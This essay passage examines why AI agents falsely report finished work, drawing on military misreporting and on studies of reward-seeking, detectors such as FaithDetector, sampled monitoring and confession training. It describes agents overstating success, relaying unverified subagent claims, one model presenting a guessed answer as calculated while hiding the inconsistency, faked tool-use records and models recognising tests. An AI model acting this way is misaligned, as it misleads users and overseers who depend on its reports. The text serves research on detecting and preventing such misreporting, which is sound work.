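Smyth and colleagues propose this explanation and an alternative. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did what it reported, training would never have taught it to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The agent would start reporting work it had not done only later, on harder tasks. Guo and colleagues add that a failed tool often returns only a brief error message that doesn't explain what to do next, so an agent may carry on as if nothing important had happened. None of these researchers tested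 whether their explanation was the cause.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, came closer to testing whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and those for the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

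| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which is good evidence that the later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Invented documents were a better way to create that belief than a line in the prompt, because a model may recognise such a line as a test.

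The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 that didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference could lie in the models, their training or the details of the experiment. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released product would normally have.

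A habit can also spread without being rewarded. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a very simple simulated agent with a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait became more common if it tended to occur alongside high-quality actions, and rarer if it tended to occur alongside low-quality ones.

Training that rewards successful attempts could make confident reports more common, even if the grader never reads them. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task and half of them succeed. It declares that everything is done at the end of 45 of the 50 successes but only 30 of the 50 failures. The declaration therefore appears in 75 percent of all attempts and 90 percent of the rewarded ones. Reinforcing the successes would make it more common, and the agent might then use it more often after failures too. Nobody has shown that false success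 reports arise this way.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring training pressures, so that researchers can test which ones make a trait more common. If graders reward false claims directly, developers need graders that can check the work, but a better grader of results might not be enough if the claims spread because they accompany success. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied, so giving an agent a wider range of tasks might strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

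### What developers measure themselves

AI companies now look for false success reports from their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

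These measurements have an advantage over outside studies, because a company can examine how people use its models. But companies choose the tests and publish the results for products they sell, so they have some of the same conflict of interest as a commander who rates his own unit.

OpenAI has also tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues report that the company did this after blaming o3's false claims about its actions on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without helping much with tedious ones, but it is hard to tell because the researchers didn't test o3 on the same reviews.

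GPT-6 Astra made few false claims in the robot tests, which is more encouraging, but that result comes from only 20 failures on a very different kind of task. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't show whether the newest models report their work more honestly.

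## What the military record suggests for checking AI agents, and where the comparison fails

A company that relies on an AI agent's final report is much like a headquarters that relies on a battalion's. Both reward the results they can measure and seldom see the work itself. Military experience is a good guide to how false statements get into such reports and spread, but a poor guide to motive, because an AI agent cannot be promoted.

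### Real work and overstated results

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions. In each case, the agent admitted the problem after a user challenged the claim. In 69 percent of the claims, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing substantial real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a genuine health check, but the check had tested the older version, which was still running. Afghanistan's biometric payroll had a similar weakness, since a fingerprint on file didn't show that a soldier was still on duty.

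Training can reward an inflated report even when the work hasn't improved. Yang and colleagues cite an AI model, trained to simulate the output of software tools, that learned to add assurances of success. An AI judge gave it higher scores, although its simulations were no more accurate. But judges don't always reward persuasive language. In another experiment they cite, persuasive answers with no content won less than 1 percent of comparisons.

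### Claims passed on by a second agent

In one of the coding sessions, an audio player produced no sound, and a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The lead agent stated as fact in its final report that the component "doesn't carry audio data", which nobody had established. A staff officer who copies "kills claimed" into a column headed "kills" makes the same mistake.

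Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 raises this problem because another AI model, Claude Mythos 5, pointed it out. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 replied that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaved when it directed other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

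Anthropic published the criticism, called it broadly reasonable and said it planned to study such settings. The card does not report how often Opus 5 does this. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the company's main behavioural audit still had relatively thin coverage of agents working together.

A lead agent may still be better than none. Zartis' *The Compounding Errors Problem*, a software company's summary of a 2025 study, says that groups of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The study covered errors in general, not just false reports, but it suggests that a coordinator can filter out some mistakes even if it passes on others.

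### Reporters without careers

An AI agent has no career or comrades to protect, and it can't collect a dead soldier's wages. It therefore lacks the motive for keeping ghost soldiers on the payroll and much of the motive behind the My Lai cover-up. But training that rewards the agent for scoring well on a measure can still make false claims in its reports more common, even if the agent has no ambition.

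An agent may also give a false account because someone told it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false when its instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. A manager may therefore be able to order a favorable report, as General Davidson did in Saigon.

AI agents have no one like Ronald Ridenhour, who exposed the My Lai massacre, so some of their falsehoods are harder to discover. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 counts unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing as a concerning behaviour, with good reason, since an agent can misjudge what it has seen. But this means a company shouldn't count on its agents to report one another to outsiders.

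Several writers have applied principal-agent theory to AI. In 2019 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract, since no contract can list everything an employer wants. Human employees fill many of the gaps from law, custom and common sense, but an AI system can do so only if its developers give it some equivalent. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the theory to identify problems such as unequal information. He doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual solutions, will work well on agents that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret.

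The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that principal-agent theory gives little reason to expect delegation to go worse just because the agent is smarter than the principal. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the existing models provide little evidence either way, because they rarely include an agent far more capable than its principal and usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract.

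That argument was about whether advanced AI would escape human control, and false reports are a narrower problem. The theory's account of unequal information seems to apply well to them, because the agent has seen the work and the user hasn't. Its account of incentives needs more adapting, because a company can't offer an agent a bonus for honesty, though a developer can change what training rewards.

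### Records, repeat runs and retraining

The record of an agent's steps often includes the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In one example from Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5, the model was answering a multiple-choice question that required it to subtract a company's liabilities from its assets. It got 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600 and presented this as the result of its calculation. In its private reasoning, it had decided to leave out a total that would have shown the inconsistency.

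General Peers had no record of what officers were thinking when they reported on My Lai. An AI agent's log may include its written reasoning, but the log can be incomplete. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they started with, because the records didn't establish the state of the work. The written reasoning may also leave out whatever produced the answer.

Developers can also run the same task many times, whereas an army cannot repeat a battle such as Mortain to measure how often its pilots overclaim. For Opus 5, Anthropic used about 1,600 scenarios and ran each twice, with one AI model probing Opus 5 and another scoring its behaviour, including any false claims of completion. If an agent misreports a particular task 5 percent of the time, two runs have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and 60 runs have a 95 percent chance.

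These repeat runs show how an agent behaves in a test, which may differ from how it behaves at work. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5, when asked, could distinguish real usage from a synthetic copy 95 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that it reports more honestly in tests, but a unit that can recognise an inspection can prepare for it. Anthropic has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The impossible tasks are useful because agents in earlier experiments often hid that they couldn't do what the user had asked.

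The largest difference may be that a developer can retrain the agent. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords. It checked all the tasks of that kind and removed the faulty ones from future training. An army that finds it has been rewarding false body counts can change its rules just as quickly, but it still has thousands of officers who learned under the old rules.

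Most companies that use agents don't train them, though. They can change an agent's instructions or buy a different model, but they depend on the developer to train bad behavior out of a model. The Americans were in a similar position with the Afghan army, because they funded its payroll but didn't control its attendance records.

### Too many reports, and copies that share mistakes

An agent can produce reports much faster than people can check them. To review the final phase of Opus 5's training, Anthropic used AI tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, or about one in 3,750, and a human examined the noteworthy findings. The full record existed, but the people in charge still learned about most of it from a subordinate's summaries.

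Even very rare failures add up at that scale. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least as serious as the multiple-choice answer in fewer than 0.01 percent of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored. That could still mean almost 100 in every million outputs, and an automated monitor probably misses some.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems to, because copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses. Suppose a checker misses 20 percent of false claims. Two checkers with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), but two with identical weaknesses would still miss 20 percent. A second copy may catch an occasional slip, because a model's answers vary from run to run, but it is less likely to catch a mistake the model makes every time.

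Even different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. An army that compares the cook's figures with the paymaster's is checking records that two people keep for different reasons. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is probably an ordinary program that logs which files the agent opened, since it isn't prone to the same errors as the model.

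One advantage of shared mistakes is that a developer who fixes a fault in one copy of a model can fix it in all of them, whereas dismissing one dishonest colonel doesn't change the others.

### A detector that compares claims with the record

Yang and colleagues picked 500 coding sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, whatever the reason, so the 37 percent is not a rate of lying. Many of the 162 reports were mostly accurate, and 62 had only one unfaithful claim.

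Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of everything that happened before the agent wrote it, but nothing that happened afterwards. It picks out the claims that can be checked and looks for the four kinds of problem found in the earlier cases:

- Misreported observations, such as a wrong count.
- Evidence that belongs to a different file or version.
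- Overstated success.
- Faulty technical explanations.

It judges each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes its evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
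|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

The paper's main score is macro-F1, which balances missed problems against false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93 percent and the simple request 80 percent.

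FaithDetector caught 87 percent of unfaithful claims and could in principle check every report, whereas military auditors can usually inspect only a sample. But because it relies on the record, it would not flag an agent that tests a program under unrealistic conditions and accurately reports that the test passed.

The detector's alarms would also become less reliable if agents became more honest. About 21 percent of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If that share fell to 2 percent and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag 174 out of 10,000 claims and wrongly flag about 220, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

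Two of the researchers produced the human labels used to score FaithDetector, and they acknowledge that the labels may share some of its errors. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the results may not apply to private company software. Some false alarms arose because FaithDetector applied a stricter standard than the researchers did. In one case, an agent said that a standard installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted this because the command normally does so, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked.

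### Tying each claim to its evidence

Yang and colleagues also want every report of success to state the exact version it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. One agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the real service. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. The agent should have reported that the plugin passed a test with a stand-in and that nobody had tried it with the real service.

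Reports that showed each claim beside the output it was based on would have exposed several of the errors in the study. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". The remaining line showed that the checker had run on 236 files, but not whether it had found errors. A user who saw that line beside the claim could have noticed that it didn't support the claim. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

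The military record suggests that whoever makes a report shouldn't be the only one choosing or supplying the evidence for it. Russian units responded to the demand for video by filming flags in villages they didn't hold, and some AI agents have faked records of tool use. It would be safer if the software that runs the agent automatically attached the relevant part of the log. Ukraine's scheme similarly relies on checkers outside the units that claim the strikes.

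Yang and colleagues also recommend scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator could write three reports of the same finished work: one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it hides real progress. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting. The cautious version matters because an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to say very little. Agents trained against an imperfect detector might also learn to write false claims that it misses.

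### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI has tried giving GPT-5 a separate reward for admitting what it did wrong. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained the model on ordinary tasks most of the time. In the other 25 percent of cases, it did a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. Another AI model judged whether this confession was accurate, and GPT-5 was rewarded for accuracy whether or not it had broken the policy.

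eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* says that in a confession, the model must list the explicit and implicit requirements its answer was supposed to meet, not just safety rules, and state what it was uncertain about. The quality of the original answer does not affect the confession's score.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compared rewarding a model for reporting its own misbehavior to an "anonymous tip line". The model collects that reward and also keeps whatever it earned by misbehaving. Aviation's confidential reporting system also protects pilots who admit their mistakes, but it doesn't reward the mistakes.

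The design therefore gives a model little reason to make its first report honest. Suppose the grader in the earlier example, which gives 1 point for a false claim of complete work and 0.6 for an honest report of partial work, never checks the record. An accurate confession earns 1 more point, and an inaccurate one earns nothing.

| First report | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|
| False | Accurate | 2.0 |
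| False | Conceals it | 1.0 |
| Honest | Accurate | 1.6 |

The model's best strategy is to make the false claim and then confess. The first report is still false, so a user has to read the confession to learn what went wrong. The confession also stays useful only as long as developers don't penalise the behaviour it admits to. If they did, the model would have a reason to hide that behaviour, like a soldier in an after-action review that affects evaluations.

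OpenAI announced in December 2025 that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, its model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases. This is encouraging, but the model hid a larger share of its misbehaviour than that, because the 4.4 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. A confession also can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't noticed. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said it had fixed a database, but its code had been discarding every instruction. The agent discovered this only after the user reported the same errors.

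Anthropic has also reported more openness from its models, though in their ordinary answers rather than in a separate confession. Opus 5 was much better than recent Claude models at disclosing its own bad or lazy work, and Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But Opus 5's confessions were sometimes over-dramatic, and Anthropic staff complained of confident, unsupported claims followed by "theatrical retractions".
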